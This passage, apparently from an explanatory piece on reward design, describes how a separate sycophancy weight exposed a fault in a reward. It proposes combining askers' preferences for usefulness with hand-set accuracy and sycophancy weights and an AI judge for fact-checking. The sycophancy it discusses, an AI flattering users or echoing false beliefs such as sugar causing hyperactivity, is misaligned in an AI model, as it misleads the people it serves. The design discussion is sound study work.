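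The fault was easy to see and correct because the reward had a separate weight for sycophancy. If the same judge had given a single score, the developer might not have noticed the fault until after tuning. This suggests dividing the work between askers and AI judges instead of choosing one. A developer could use the askers' choices to fit the weights for usefulness, set the weights for accuracy and sycophancy by hand, and have an AI judge check the facts. The parent's choices would then affect how the party advice is scored for usefulness, but not whether the claim that sugar makes children hyperactive is judged accurate.
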